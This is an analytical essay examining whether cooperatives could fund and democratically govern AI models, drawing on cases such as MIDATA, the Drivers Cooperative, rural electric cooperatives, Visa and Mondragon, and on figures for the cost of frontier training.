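The Public AI Inference Utility, which Schneider advised, is a consumer cooperative that offers Switzerland's publicly developed models. Its members also share a service rather than train the models, but the Swiss institutions that train them are public and, at least in principle, answer to voters. A cooperative that needs someone else's models may be better off with a public supplier than with a company, provided the supplier keeps its models up to date.

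CUltivate is an American AI platform founded by three organisations that serve credit unions. They plan for credit unions to own a majority of it. According to CU Times, a trade publication, the founders describe it as the first foundational model built for credit unions, and they train it on material from the industry. A committee of credit union leaders will oversee data selection and model updates.

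That arrangement could give members more influence over training than the Inference Cooperative does. But the committee is only advisory, and the credit unions will hold the votes. Their millions of savers could influence the model only by electing a credit union's board, which would then have to use the credit union's stake in CUltivate. It isn't yet clear how much control even the credit unions will have.

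### MIDATA and consent to use health data

Data cooperatives have been operating for longer than AI cooperatives, and the best known is MIDATA. Researchers from ETH Zürich and the Bern University of Applied Sciences helped found it in 2015. People open an account and deposit copies of their health records or data from their phones, which researchers can then ask to use.

When researchers request data, an ethics board must first approve the project. Each account holder then decides whether to release their own data to it. Agreeing to one study doesn't commit them to the next. They can withdraw their data at any time, though this can't erase what researchers have already learned from it.

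The technology makes this consent hard to bypass. MIDATA encrypts each person's data separately, and only that person has the key. The 2017 article *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* explains that even the managers couldn't read the data without permission. One of MIDATA's founders said that three outside companies had tested the platform's security, two of them with teams of ethical hackers.

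This ties a decision to its enforcement more closely than a vote on an AI model normally would, because no administrator can quietly overrule an account holder who refuses. It would be hard to do the same for a large model. Health records can be divided into thousands of accounts, each with its own key, but every user of a model relies on the same weights. Members would have to decide together, and the minority would have to accept the result.

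#### Who governs MIDATA

MIDATA account holders have to join the cooperative to get a vote. Membership cost 40 Swiss francs in the early years. Members set the cooperative's policies at a general assembly and elect its ethics board, according to MIDATA's *My Data*. Account holders who don't join can refuse to share their own data, but they can't vote on who reviews requests for data.

The split between individual consent and collective voting seems good for data, because it protects people who never attend a meeting, which is probably most people. READ-COOP users who dislike a decision about its models have no equivalent protection and can only stop using the service.

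#### Uptake and income

MIDATA has attracted many of its users through research apps. One of them, Ally Science, collected data on pollen allergies across Switzerland and required its users to have a MIDATA account. It had 8,100 registered users by July 2018. That was a respectable number for a medical study, but it shows interest in tracking hay fever more than in governing a cooperative.

MIDATA operates as a nonprofit and puts any surplus back into its services. It doesn't pay people for their data and compares taking part to giving blood. Its public description includes no membership total or income figures, so it is hard to tell how much of its support comes from members. Even if all 8,100 Ally Science users had joined, a single round of fees would have brought in only 324,000 francs.

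In June 2026, onlineinfo.ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft* still listed the cooperative as an active company in Zürich. That year, SERO, an app that MIDATA lists among its successes, won a medical award. MIDATA hopes that other countries will set up their own cooperatives on its open-source platform. More than ten years after its founding, it has shown that people can control access to their health data through a cooperative, but it hasn't become a standard part of medical research.

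Mendonça and colleagues describe how JoinData, a Dutch cooperative, similarly lets farmers decide which companies may use data from their farms, which makes the farmers less dependent on any one technology supplier. Farmers may have a stronger reason to take part than patients do, because the data can directly affect the price and quality of the services they buy.

### The cooperatives that never opened

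Published accounts are mostly about cooperatives that survived. In their review, Mendonça and colleagues warn that large memberships can deadlock, that secure computing can be too expensive, and that people lose interest if they see no benefit. These are plausible reasons for failure, but the researchers don't identify a data cooperative that closed for any of them, so it's difficult to say how common such failures are.

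Terras and colleagues cite a figure from a business website that 80 per cent of cooperatives survive their first five years, compared with 44 per cent of companies in general. This may be partly because some projects that can't find enough support are never registered as cooperatives, so they don't appear in the statistics. READ-COOP's founders, for example, collected letters of intent from future members before they registered it. Terras and colleagues also note that platform cooperatives still have an almost negligible share of the market.

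In 2012 and 2013, Mühlberger discussed a cooperative through which universities would buy text recognition in bulk at a lower price. It never opened, but part of the idea survived in READ-COOP.

The other plan, which Schneider proposed in *An inference cooperative for academic AI* in June 2026, is for American universities to run open-weight models together. Each university would help elect the board, which would include student representatives. The cooperative would start on rented servers and might later own data centres. Schneider thinks it could match the price of the universities' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he relied on AI tools for the financial models and can't fully vouch for them.

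In November the universities were still discussing the plan. Schneider found it too large to carry out alone, grew impatient and started the Inference Cooperative instead. Delay was likely because each university has its own budget, lawyers and computing department, and none gains much by committing first. Universities would also have to decide who was liable if a model harmed a student, and they may prefer to leave that risk with an outside company.

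READ-COOP and the Inference Cooperative avoided this problem because each already had a working service when it asked people to join. A small group built the service, and members later took over some or all of the control. This is probably the easier way to start an AI cooperative, but the terms of the handover matter a lot because the founders write the rules while they still have all the power.

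### Feasible, but at a small scale

Cooperatives can own useful AI models and run services that people want to pay for. READ-COOP has trained its own models for years, and the Inference Cooperative put a usable service under its members' control within weeks. After these examples, it is hard to doubt that members can manage at least some AI systems.

Yet these organisations have had an easier job than the owner of a frontier model would. Almost everyone at READ-COOP wants accurate transcriptions of old documents. Terras and colleagues observe that cooperatives have generally succeeded where members had similar interests. Members of a cooperative that owned a general-purpose model might disagree about military contracts, political speech or whether to build a stronger model, and no compromise would satisfy all of them.

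These cooperatives also haven't faced a determined attempt to steal something dangerous. A thief who copied READ-COOP's weights could damage its business but couldn't do much harm to anyone else. MIDATA holds more sensitive material, and because it uses separate keys, one stolen key shouldn't open every account. Neither example shows whether a cooperative could stop a foreign intelligence service from taking a single file worth billions.

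The members' powers are also largely untested. Nobody at the Inference Cooperative has tried to dismiss the manager, and the published accounts describe no case of members at any of these cooperatives forcing staff to withdraw a model in an emergency. OpenAI's board found in 2023 that a right to dismiss the chief executive can fail when the staff refuse to accept the decision. A small cooperative whose manager is a volunteer or a colleague may never face such a conflict.

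Money may be the biggest difference. The members of READ-COOP and the Inference Cooperative did not have to pay to develop their first models. READ-COOP began with technology from two EU projects that had cost the public €10.6 million, and the Inference Cooperative uses models that others paid to train. A single frontier training run could cost several hundred times that €10.6 million, and no cooperative has yet tried to finance one.

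## Can a cooperative pay for a frontier model?

A cooperative with enough members could probably pay for one frontier training run. It would be much harder to pay for the research beforehand, the machines that serve the model, and a better model the following year.

### What the labs spend

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. The estimates had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. They include only the share of the hardware's price that the run uses up, so a developer that had to buy its own chips would need far more money upfront. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, forecast in 2024 that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

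The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Developers first run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, not counting salaries. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released.

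Spending has risen steeply since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate.

To raise $10 billion, a cooperative would need $100 from each of 100 million members, or $10 million from each of 1,000 institutions.

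| What the money would buy | Total | From each of 100 million people | From each of 1,000 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, at OpenAI's 2024 level | $500 million | $5 | $500,000 |
| All research computing, at OpenAI's 2024 level | $5 billion | $50 | $5 million |
| One large data centre | $38 billion | $380 | $38 million |
| A year of computing, at Anthropic's rate in late 2026 | $40 billion | $400 | $40 million |

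A contribution of a hundred dollars per member is less than the €250 that READ-COOP charges an individual for a share, but READ-COOP had only 227 members. The International Cooperative Alliance represents about a billion people, and a hundred dollars from one in ten of them would be enough to pay for a frontier model. Most of them joined a cooperative to shop, save or sell their crops, so they would need another reason to put money into AI.

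Members wouldn't have to cover the whole yearly bill, because customers would pay to use the model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. A cooperative with a popular model could also cover much of its spending with revenue from customers.

The difficulty is paying for everything before that point. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion in revenue, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors or lenders had to make up most of the difference.

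Investors fund frontier models in return for a claim on future profits. In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so $11 billion bought less than 1 per cent of the company. Investors accept such a small stake because it may become much more valuable and they can sell it later. Shares in a cooperative normally offer neither advantage, since the cooperative limits the return on them and buys them back at face value, if at all.

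### The horizon problem

Members may also oppose investments that would be good for the cooperative, because a member who leaves before an investment has paid off loses the rest of the return. Economists call this the horizon problem.

Suppose that a cooperative can invest a dollar of a member's money in something that earns 15 cents a year for ever, and that the member could earn 10 per cent elsewhere. Discounted at 10 per cent, the whole stream of income is worth

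0.15 / 0.10 = $1.50

An investor with a transferable share would gladly put in the dollar, even if they planned to sell after five years, because the buyer would pay for the remaining income. A member who leaves after five years without a transferable share receives only five payments, which are worth

0.15 × (1 − 1/1.10⁵) / 0.10 ≈ $0.57

This member would lose 43 cents on an investment that creates 50 cents of value. They would break even only if they stayed for about 12 years or the investment earned more than 26 cents a year. The same reasoning applies if the cooperative pays its members through lower prices instead of cash.

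The problem also affects how members vote. Those who expect to leave soon tend to favor lower prices now over spending on research. They also have a good reason to support selling the cooperative, because a sale would pay them for future income they would otherwise lose when they left.

The horizon problem may be less serious for an AI model than for a dairy or a power station. If each dollar invested in a model earned 60 cents a year for two years before the model became obsolete, those earnings would have a present value of about $1.04, and a member who stayed for five years would receive all of them. But the cooperative would have to ask for money again every two years. The horizon problem would still apply to spending that pays off slowly, such as data centres and basic research.

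Large cooperatives also face a free-rider problem. If a cooperative asks 100 million people to pay $100 each, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so people are tempted to wait for others to pay and then join. The cooperative could charge latecomers more or reserve the service for members, but either would slow its growth.

### What each remedy costs in control

Cooperatives have several ways to raise more capital. Each gives somebody other than the voting members some influence.

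| Remedy | How it helps | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Redeemable shares | Members get their capital back when they leave | Members who threaten to withdraw, or the board if it can delay repayment |
| Non-voting investor shares | Outsiders supply capital without being able to outvote members | Investors whose money the cooperative will need again |
| Member debt | Members earn interest and know when they will be repaid | The largest lenders, and all lenders if the cooperative defaults |
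| Public loans | The cooperative can borrow for longer or at lower interest | The government, through the conditions of the loan |

With redeemable shares, the member in the example would get their dollar back after five years. That repayment is worth 62 cents today, which brings the total to $1.19 and makes the investment worthwhile. But the cooperative has to fund the repayment, and members are most likely to leave just after an expensive model has failed. A board could postpone repayments to protect the cooperative, but members would then be less certain of getting their money out.

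Non-voting shares can raise very large sums. When Anthropic went public, it sold $26 billion of them to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, at $83 each, the same price the public paid for voting shares (Anthropic, 2026). These companies also do business with Anthropic, and Anthropic will generally convert the shares into voting ones if the holders sell them to an unrelated buyer. A cooperative would have to rule out that conversion. It would also have to choose between offering investors an uncapped share of profits, which would break with the principle of limited returns, and a capped share, which would attract less money.

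Investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next model, so a cooperative that needed their money every year or two might consult them before it consulted its members.

Borrowing doesn't change who holds the votes as long as the cooperative makes its payments. But lenders normally want collateral, and a model that may soon be obsolete is poor collateral. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic dealt with this problem. A separate company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can have the chips sold if the payments stop. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest. The rest of the debt pays 8.5 per cent because it lacks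 Broadcom's protection and is repaid last.

A consortium cooperative could try something similar, using its members' promises to buy computing in place of Anthropic's lease. If 1,000 institutions borrowed $10 billion together at 8.5 per cent and repaid it in equal instalments over five years, each would owe about $2.5 million a year. A guarantor that brought the rate down to 5.75 per cent would reduce this only to $2.4 million, so its main benefit would be persuading lenders to take part at all. Large universities and hospitals might be able to afford these payments. But if 200 members dropped out, each of the others would owe about $3.2 million a year at 8.5 per cent. Lenders would therefore probably insist on contracts that members couldn't leave early, even if they disagreed with how the cooperative used the model.

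### How little platform cooperatives have raised

Existing platform cooperatives work with far smaller sums. For *Mapping Platform Cooperatives*, Tortorici (2025) approached about 245 organisations and received 86 responses in 2024. He classified 27 respondents as active platform cooperatives, meaning they were mainly online, connected different groups of users, and at least partly followed cooperative principles.

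| Investment since the cooperative was founded | Number of cooperatives |
|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 | 14 |
| $100,001 to $500,000 | 6 |
| $500,001 to $1 million | 4 |
| More than $1 million | 3 |

The money came mostly from worker-members and grants, with some from donations and crowdfunding. Almost none came from banks or venture capitalists. Managers ranked limited access to finance as their top problem, ahead of finding customers and getting members to take part.

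The survey doesn't prove that these cooperatives would have grown with more capital. Some kinds of business need very little, and one of the largest cooperatives in the sample said it had needed no investment. Managers of any small company might also complain about finance. Only about a third of the organisations replied, so the 27 may not be typical. Tortorici separately identified more than 60 projects that were inactive or had failed, but the survey can't show how many ran out of money.

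Even so, only three of the 27 had ever raised more than $1 million, and a $10 billion model would cost ten thousand times that.

### The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative, one of the best-known platform cooperatives, shows what can happen when members can't afford the technology they depend on. It launched publicly in New York in May 2021 as a driver-owned alternative to Uber and Lyft. For *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) spent three months at the cooperative in 2024, held 16 interviews with founders, drivers, staff and others involved, and followed its meetings and internal chats.

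The cooperative started well, raising $300,000 from foundations and $1.6 million through crowdfunding. In 2022 it had revenue of $6.1 million, and its drivers completed 165,000 trips.

The app was the main expense. It had to match drivers with passengers in real time, track both and plan routes, and passengers expected it to work as smoothly as Uber's. The cooperative spent $600,000 on it in 2022 alone. Engineers in New York charged the market rate of $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned $20 to $40. Many drivers thought the app was using up money that should have gone to them.

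The app also had serious faults. It couldn't handle shared rides, and it couldn't prove that a driver had completed a job, so the companies that subcontracted the work could withhold payment. In December 2023, a driver wrote in an internal chat that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month. That was all the cooperative had left after paying its drivers, so there was no money for dispatchers or accounting.

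#### From Uber's rival to subcontractor

The cooperative had always planned to do some paratransit, transport for disabled people who can't easily use buses and trains. It paid better than ordinary rides, and New York's transport authority arranged more than 30,000 such trips a day. The founders hoped it would give them a steady base for competing with Uber. By the summer of 2024, paratransit was practically the whole business. The cooperative got the rides through a subcontractor that often paid late and dispatched them with another company's software.

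The cooperative had advertised 12,000 members, but fewer than 50 drivers were working full time. Revenue had fallen by about 60 per cent. Tortorici measures the fall from 2022 in his paper, but in his slides for a later talk, *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?* (2026), he dates it to the first six months of 2024. When he tried to book a ride in New York in April 2024, the app didn't work because the cooperative had stopped paying for the Google services it relied on.

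#### An app without a cooperative

The members then lost the app. Erik Forman, the founder who had led its development, left the board in October 2023. He and some of the engineers kept working on the software through a new company, fixed many of its faults and offered it to driver cooperatives in other cities. Groups in Minneapolis and Colorado began using it in 2024, while the New York drivers, whose cooperative had paid for the original version, were still using someone else's system.

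Tortorici compares this to a blown head gasket, a failed seal between two parts of an engine. He thinks the pressure to build expensive technology quickly pushed the drivers and engineers apart. He also points to poorly drafted rules, weak communication and leaders with more radical political aims than many of the drivers had, but accepts that a single case can't establish which cause mattered most. He sympathises with the movement and prefers to call the episode a defeat rather than a failure. The cooperative survived, and its members elected a new board in September 2024. A year later they had access to the app again.

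A lack of money seems to have weakened the members' control as well as their business. The members had the votes, but the engineers understood the code and could carry on without them. An AI cooperative could face the same problem if it ran short of money and its researchers left, taking their skills or a copy of the weights. READ-COOP avoided much of this pressure because public grants had paid for its early technology.

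### Electricity lines built with public loans

American farmers faced a comparable shortage of capital in the 1930s, when only about one farm in ten had electricity. Private utilities expected rural lines to lose money because the customers lived far apart. In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to cooperatives that farmers could usually join for about $5. By the early 1950s roughly nine farms in ten had power.

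From 1944 the loans had generous terms, with 2 per cent interest and up to 35 years to repay, so members in later decades helped to pay for the lines they used. Electric cooperatives also adopted a partial remedy for the horizon problem. They credit each member with a share of any surplus and pay it out years later, often to people who have moved away.

The farmers gave up some control in return. The agency took mortgages on the lines, checked construction plans and set accounting rules. That was probably a good bargain, because inexperienced boards got engineering help and members still elected their own directors. A government that lent billions for a frontier model would want more control. It might demand a say over foreign members, military use or the release of the weights, and the cooperative could hardly refuse if it had no other lender.

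Power lines were also much easier to finance. They last for decades, the technology was well understood, and each cooperative had a local market largely to itself. A 35-year loan makes little sense for a model that rivals may overtake within a year. Such a loan would suit a data centre's buildings and power supply better. But servers account for about 60 per cent of the cost of owning and running a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, and operators have to replace them far sooner than power lines.

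Federal lending to cooperatives is still the clearest proof that they can build expensive infrastructure without rich members. It also suggests that the money must come from a government willing to wait a long time for repayment.

### Why the banks gave up Visa

Visa financed itself without government loans because its members were banks. Bank of America launched the card that became Visa in 1958, and in 1970 the banks that issued it took over the network through a company they owned together. Banks couldn't sell their memberships. They paid fees according to their card business, and larger banks had more votes, so Visa was a consortium with weighted voting.

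The arrangement worked partly because the shared network was a small part of the total cost. Each bank lent to its own cardholders and signed up its own shops, while Visa ran the computers, the brand and the common rules. The banks also needed one another, since a card that only one bank's shops accepted was of little use. Most of the cost of a frontier model, by contrast, is in the part that members would share.

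Visa converted mainly for legal reasons. Retailers complained that competing banks used the network to fix the fees shops paid on card purchases. Visa agreed in 2003 to pay retailers about $2 billion, and in 2007 it settled a separate case with American Express for up to $2.25 billion. A company with outside shareholders and independent directors would look less like a cartel of banks. Mastercard had already gone public in 2006 for similar reasons.

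Visa had commercial motives for converting too. It consisted of several regional associations, and its managers wanted a single company that could make decisions faster. Most of the regional bodies merged in 2007, and the new company raised $17.9 billion in March 2008, then the largest flotation in American history. It set aside $3 billion for lawsuits and used most of the rest to buy back shares from the banks. The horizon problem helps to explain why conversion appealed to the banks. They had a valuable asset they couldn't sell, and conversion paid them at once for profits they would otherwise have received only through membership. Members of many British building societies accepted conversion in the 1990s for a similar payout.

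Visa grew into a worldwide business over nearly four decades of bank ownership, so a lack of funding wasn't why it gave up member ownership. Member banks owned Visa's European association until 2016, when they sold it to Visa. If competing companies jointly owned an AI model and agreed on what to charge for it, their customers might bring lawsuits like those against Visa.

### Suppliers as a second source of control

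A cooperative that raised enough money and kept every vote with its members would still need other companies' machines. Even Anthropic, which has far more money than any AI cooperative, depends heavily on computing power rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its competitors as well as its investors and customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders.

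Anthropic has some protection because it is a large customer. By Forlini's count, it has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Deals with SpaceX and leases for its own data centres, which she lists separately, would bring the total close to the $800 billion that Mowshowitz gives. Anthropic also spent years building software that moves its work between different kinds of chip, so it can turn to another supplier if one raises its prices. A cooperative would probably start with a single supplier and have much less bargaining power.

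| Supplier | How it could put pressure on a cooperative | What the cooperative would still have if supplies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Raise prices, give others priority or close the account | Its weights, if it kept a copy elsewhere |
| Chip maker | Delay deliveries or favour larger buyers | The chips it already had |
| Guarantor of its debt | Attach conditions, or take over the lease after a default | Its weights, but perhaps nothing to run them on |
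| Developer of an open-weight model | Stop releasing new versions or tighten the licence on them | The last version released |

Guarantors are easy to overlook because they may not supply any money at the start. If Anthropic defaults on its chip lease, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. In one data centre deal that Epoch AI describes, Google promised to cover missed rent in return for the right to buy shares in the developer. A cooperative might refuse to give a guarantor shares or votes, but the guarantor could then ask for exclusive use of its chips, early access to the model or a limit on sales to competitors. Members would need to vote on such terms before the cooperative signed, because they could do little about them afterwards.

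Owning a data centre would reduce this dependence, but a large one costs $38 billion, and the cooperative would still have to buy chips. Renting from several cloud providers is cheaper but means keeping copies of the weights in more places.

Building on an open-weight model avoids most of the training cost and gives the supplier less control over the cooperative than a cloud company has. The developer can stop publishing new versions but can't take back a copy the cooperative already runs on its own machines. But in October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If new releases stopped, a cooperative that relied on them would soon fall further behind.

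A cooperative could train its own model and aim to stay slightly behind the frontier. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese developers spent relatively little on research computing over a year in 2024 and 2025: $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Split among 1,000 institutions, Z.ai's figure comes to $216,000 each, which many universities could afford. A cooperative would probably pay several times as much, because prices have risen since and the figures leave out salaries and some of Z.ai's own equipment.

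Developers that follow the leading labs may be able to spend less because they can learn from the leaders' results, although Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Some of that learning may also depend on access the leaders can cut off. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to train a competitor. A cooperative that followed the frontier lawfully would have to rely on published research, open models and its own experiments, and the leading labs would decide how much of their work to publish.

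## Do member votes keep control spread out?

Even if a cooperative got the money and hardware to build a frontier model without giving control to its lenders or suppliers, its members' votes would spread control only if members used them and managers had to act on the results. Neither is guaranteed in large cooperatives.

### Why a few people end up in charge

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels published a study of Europe's socialist parties, mainly Germany's Social Democrats. These parties campaigned for equality, yet a small group of officials ran them. Michels thought the cause was size. Thousands of people can't debate every decision, so they elect representatives and hire staff. The officials work full time, run the party's newspapers and meetings, and soon know far more than the members who are supposed to supervise them. Most members are busy and glad to leave the work to someone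 else. The officials also come to depend on their jobs and protect them, sometimes even when that hurts the party's aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, or rule by a few.

Economists and sociologists have made a similar argument about cooperatives, known as the degeneration thesis. Bretos, Errasti and Marcuello (2019), in *Is There Life After Degeneration?*, trace it to the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who thought that the few worker cooperatives to survive had mostly become "associations of capitalists". According to the thesis, competition pushes a cooperative to copy ordinary firms. It may hire workers without making them members, let managers take over the decisions, or put profit and growth ahead of its social aims. In the standard account, control passes from the founders, who decide everything together, to a board and finally to the managers.

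Even members who attend every meeting may want different things. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) that this is a drawback of shared ownership, because owners have to inform themselves, debate and form coalitions, and may still decide badly. Suppose 51 of 100 members would each gain $10 from looser rules on a model, while the other 49 would each lose $50. The majority would pass the change, leaving the members as a whole $1,940 worse off.

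Hansmann draws his evidence from the kinds of ownership that survive in practice. Two or three owners with different interests can usually bargain with each other, but firms with many owners nearly always have owners with similar interests. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically sell a single crop, although selling several would spread their risks. Local hardware shops often own the franchise company that supplies them, while fast-food restaurants rarely do. Hansmann thinks this is probably because a fast-food chain must be ready to expel a restaurant with poor standards, which is hard for equal co-owners to do. An AI cooperative might likewise hesitate to cut off a member who misused its model.

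*When Should Control Be Shared?* agrees that diverse owners can reach deadlock but disputes that this is why a single group usually has all the control. Some large firms also share control between groups. The governing council of Eroski, the Spanish supermarket chain, has six consumer members and six worker members, and a consumer chairs it.

A more basic reply is that an investor-owned lab avoids these disagreements by giving no vote to most of the people its models affect. Their interests still conflict, but the owners don't have to settle the conflict. Hansmann gives good reason to expect a diverse cooperative to be slow and quarrelsome, but much less reason to think that people without a vote would get better decisions when others decide for them.

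### How many members vote

The American electric cooperatives that grew with public loans in the 1930s are a useful test because they are large, long-established and hold regular elections. Turnout is very low. ILSR's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* found that in more than 70 per cent of the cooperatives, fewer than 10 per cent of members voted. Turnout in its examples, from 2006 to 2011, ranges from just under 3 per cent at Jackson Energy to 31 per cent on Kauai, Hawaii, one of the highest rates in the country.

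Those figures are old, but the problem persists. In May 2026, Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reported turnout of 10 per cent at Cherryland Electric in Michigan, where a director who had served for more than 42 years was standing unopposed. He found the low turnout "frustrating".

Other kinds of cooperative don't seem to do much better. Kenkel's *How Democratic is Your Cooperative?* gives an average participation rate of just over 6 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent of shareholders in companies and 21 per cent of voters in American municipal elections. The standard bylaws for American federal credit unions require only 15 members for a valid general meeting, though some have millions of members.

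Members who do vote may have no choice of candidate. At Boone Power in Indiana, the board appoints a committee of members to find candidates, and Indiana Connection's *Behind the ballot* explains that each seat needs only one candidate. Members can also stand by petition, but a board that appoints the committee has considerable influence over who joins the board.

Forcing an issue onto the agenda can be harder than winning an election. Under the 2017 text of Florida's law, published by the Florida House of Representatives, 10 per cent of an electric cooperative's members can call a special meeting. Where turnout is 5 per cent, that is twice as many members as usually vote.

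Member satisfaction may explain low turnout in some electric cooperatives, but it probably doesn't across the American South as a whole. People with cheap, reliable electricity have little reason to vote, and one Southern cooperative's manager called low turnout "a vote of confidence in the board", according to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*. But *Southern Electric Cooperatives Still Segregated* (Pace, 1984) describes a two-year study of cooperatives in 12 Southern states, where Black people made up about 24 per cent of the population in the areas served but only 2 per cent of board members.

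Smith (2026) argues in the North Carolina Law Review that the boards of electric cooperatives have shielded themselves from their members, and that regulators have left the cooperatives alone because they assume members are in control. In 2020, only seven states could fully regulate how electric cooperatives served their members. An AI cooperative might ask for similar leniency, and a government should check how many members actually vote before agreeing.

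The right to vote has some value even when members rarely use it, because they can turn to it when something alarms them. The board of the Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas had in effect chosen its own successors for years. Members sued in 2007 and won open elections the following year. But members can only revolt if they find out that something is wrong, and by then the board may already have released a dangerous model.

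### Mondragon's members and its other workers

Mondragon, the Basque group of worker cooperatives, is the best-known test of the degeneration thesis. In each cooperative, members have one vote each and elect a governing council, which appoints the general manager. The group began in 1956 with a small maker of heaters and stoves, and for decades most of its workers were members.

As Mondragon grew, the share of its workers who were members fell. When its cooperatives bought Basque firms in the 1960s to 1980s, they made the workers members. From the early 1990s they bought much larger companies, first in Spain and then abroad, and kept them as ordinary subsidiaries. According to Bretos and colleagues, non-members rose from 14 per cent of the workforce in 1991 to 70.5 per cent in 2007. The managers they interviewed said that the cooperatives had to expand to compete with multinationals and protect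 jobs at home.

Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025* puts the group's workforce at 71,415, including 26,975 people in its industrial businesses. Of those industrial workers, 9,708, or 36 per cent, work at plants outside Spain. By 2019 no foreign subsidiary had become a cooperative. *Mondragon Cooperatives and the Utopian Legacy* (2025) cites a study that found no significant differences in wages, hours or training between 11 Mondragon plants near Shanghai and other multinationals' plants in the same area.

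Differences in law and culture make it difficult to convert foreign plants into cooperatives. But the members also have a reason not to try, because workers with votes might take their plant out of the group. As one manager told Bretos and colleagues, "here in the Basque Country we are cooperatives, but not elsewhere". The members' votes did not spread control to the new workers, because the existing members decided who could join.

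Membership made a great difference to workers when Fagor Electrodomésticos, the Mondragon group's oldest cooperative, went bankrupt in 2013. It had employed about 11,000 people at its height. The group offered nearly 1,900 members early retirement or a job at another cooperative, while many non-members lost their jobs. An AI cooperative could divide people in a similar way if its engineers and paying users were members but the contractors who labelled its data were not.

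#### Attempts to restore member control

Mondragon also provides some of the best evidence against an iron law. In 2003 its congress recognised that democratic control had declined and set out to extend ownership to workers in the subsidiaries. Bretos and Errasti (2016) studied the largest such project in the industrial division, at the car parts maker Fagor Ederlan. In 2008 the company turned a subsidiary in Tafalla, in neighbouring Navarre, into a cooperative owned jointly by its workers and the parent company. By 2014, 485 of the 688 workers there were members, according to GEO, a magazine about cooperatives. The cooperative became fully independent in 2023.

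Smaller cooperatives have renewed themselves too. Langmead (2017) uses three small British worker cooperatives to challenge the degeneration thesis, the idea that decline is inevitable, and Garcia and McLachlan (2025), in *Worker cooperative regeneration*, treat renewal among Brazil's landless workers as a rebuttal of it. Renewal is probably much easier when members know one another. Ruiz and Bretos (2023), in *Challenges in the regeneration of large cooperative groups*, find that geographical dispersion weakened the sense of belonging among members of a Mondragon cooperative, and the members of an online AI cooperative would be dispersed from the start.

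The renewal at Mondragon was also incomplete. In a 2010 survey at one Ederlan plant, 23 per cent of workers rated their participation in the company at 1 out of 10, and only 7 per cent of members knew exactly what the group's cooperative principles were. When the financial crisis hit in 2008, several cooperatives put reform aside to survive. Bretos and colleagues conclude that decline and renewal can continue side by side indefinitely. This seems a better description than Michels's law, but it means that members must keep working at democracy even after they restore it.

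Member votes can also break up a federation. Irizar, a successful coach builder, left Mondragon in 2008, and the industrial groups Orona and Ulma followed in 2022. In November 2026, 70 per cent of members backed Onnera's decision to leave the Fagor group of cooperatives, according to Enpresa Bidea's *Onnera Groupek Fagor Taldea utziko du* (2026). The right to leave is a good check on a federation's leaders, but it makes it harder to pool money for as many years as a frontier model would require, because the richest cooperatives usually have the least to gain from staying.

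### Members who voted to sell

Members of some British building societies voted to end member ownership. These societies took savings and made home loans, and their savers and borrowers owned them. A 1986 law let members convert a society into a company. Between 1989 and 2000, ten societies with about two-thirds of the industry's assets either converted or sold themselves to banks.

When Halifax, the largest building society, became a bank in 1997, each qualifying member received at least 200 free shares, worth roughly £1,500 when trading began. About 97 per cent of those who voted had backed the conversion. Previous generations of members had built up much of the society's value, but only current members could vote and collect the money.

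The prospect of a windfall also attracted people known as carpetbaggers, who opened accounts at one society after another. Some campaigned for conversion. At Bradford & Bingley in 1999, members backed a plumber's resolution to convert against the board's advice. Nationwide's members rejected conversion in 1998 by less than two percentage points. Nationwide had already begun requiring new members to agree to give any future windfall to charity, and other societies adopted similar rules.

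The members voted freely and received something many of them wanted, so it would be too simple to call all this capture. But their votes moved control from savers to shareholders, and none of the converted societies survived as an independent company. Some merged with larger banks, and the government nationalised Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley in 2008.

Selling a successful AI cooperative could bring its members far more. If the cooperative had 100 million members and were worth $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's reported valuation in November 2026, each member would get $12,500. Many people who joined to keep AI out of corporate hands would find that hard to turn down.

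### When some members have more votes

A consortium cooperative may have to give more votes to members who contribute more, but a member's actual power can differ from its share of the votes. Suppose five institutions have 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 51. A member is decisive in a winning group if the group would lose without it. For example, the member with 40 votes and a member with 20 can win together, and each is decisive because neither can win alone.

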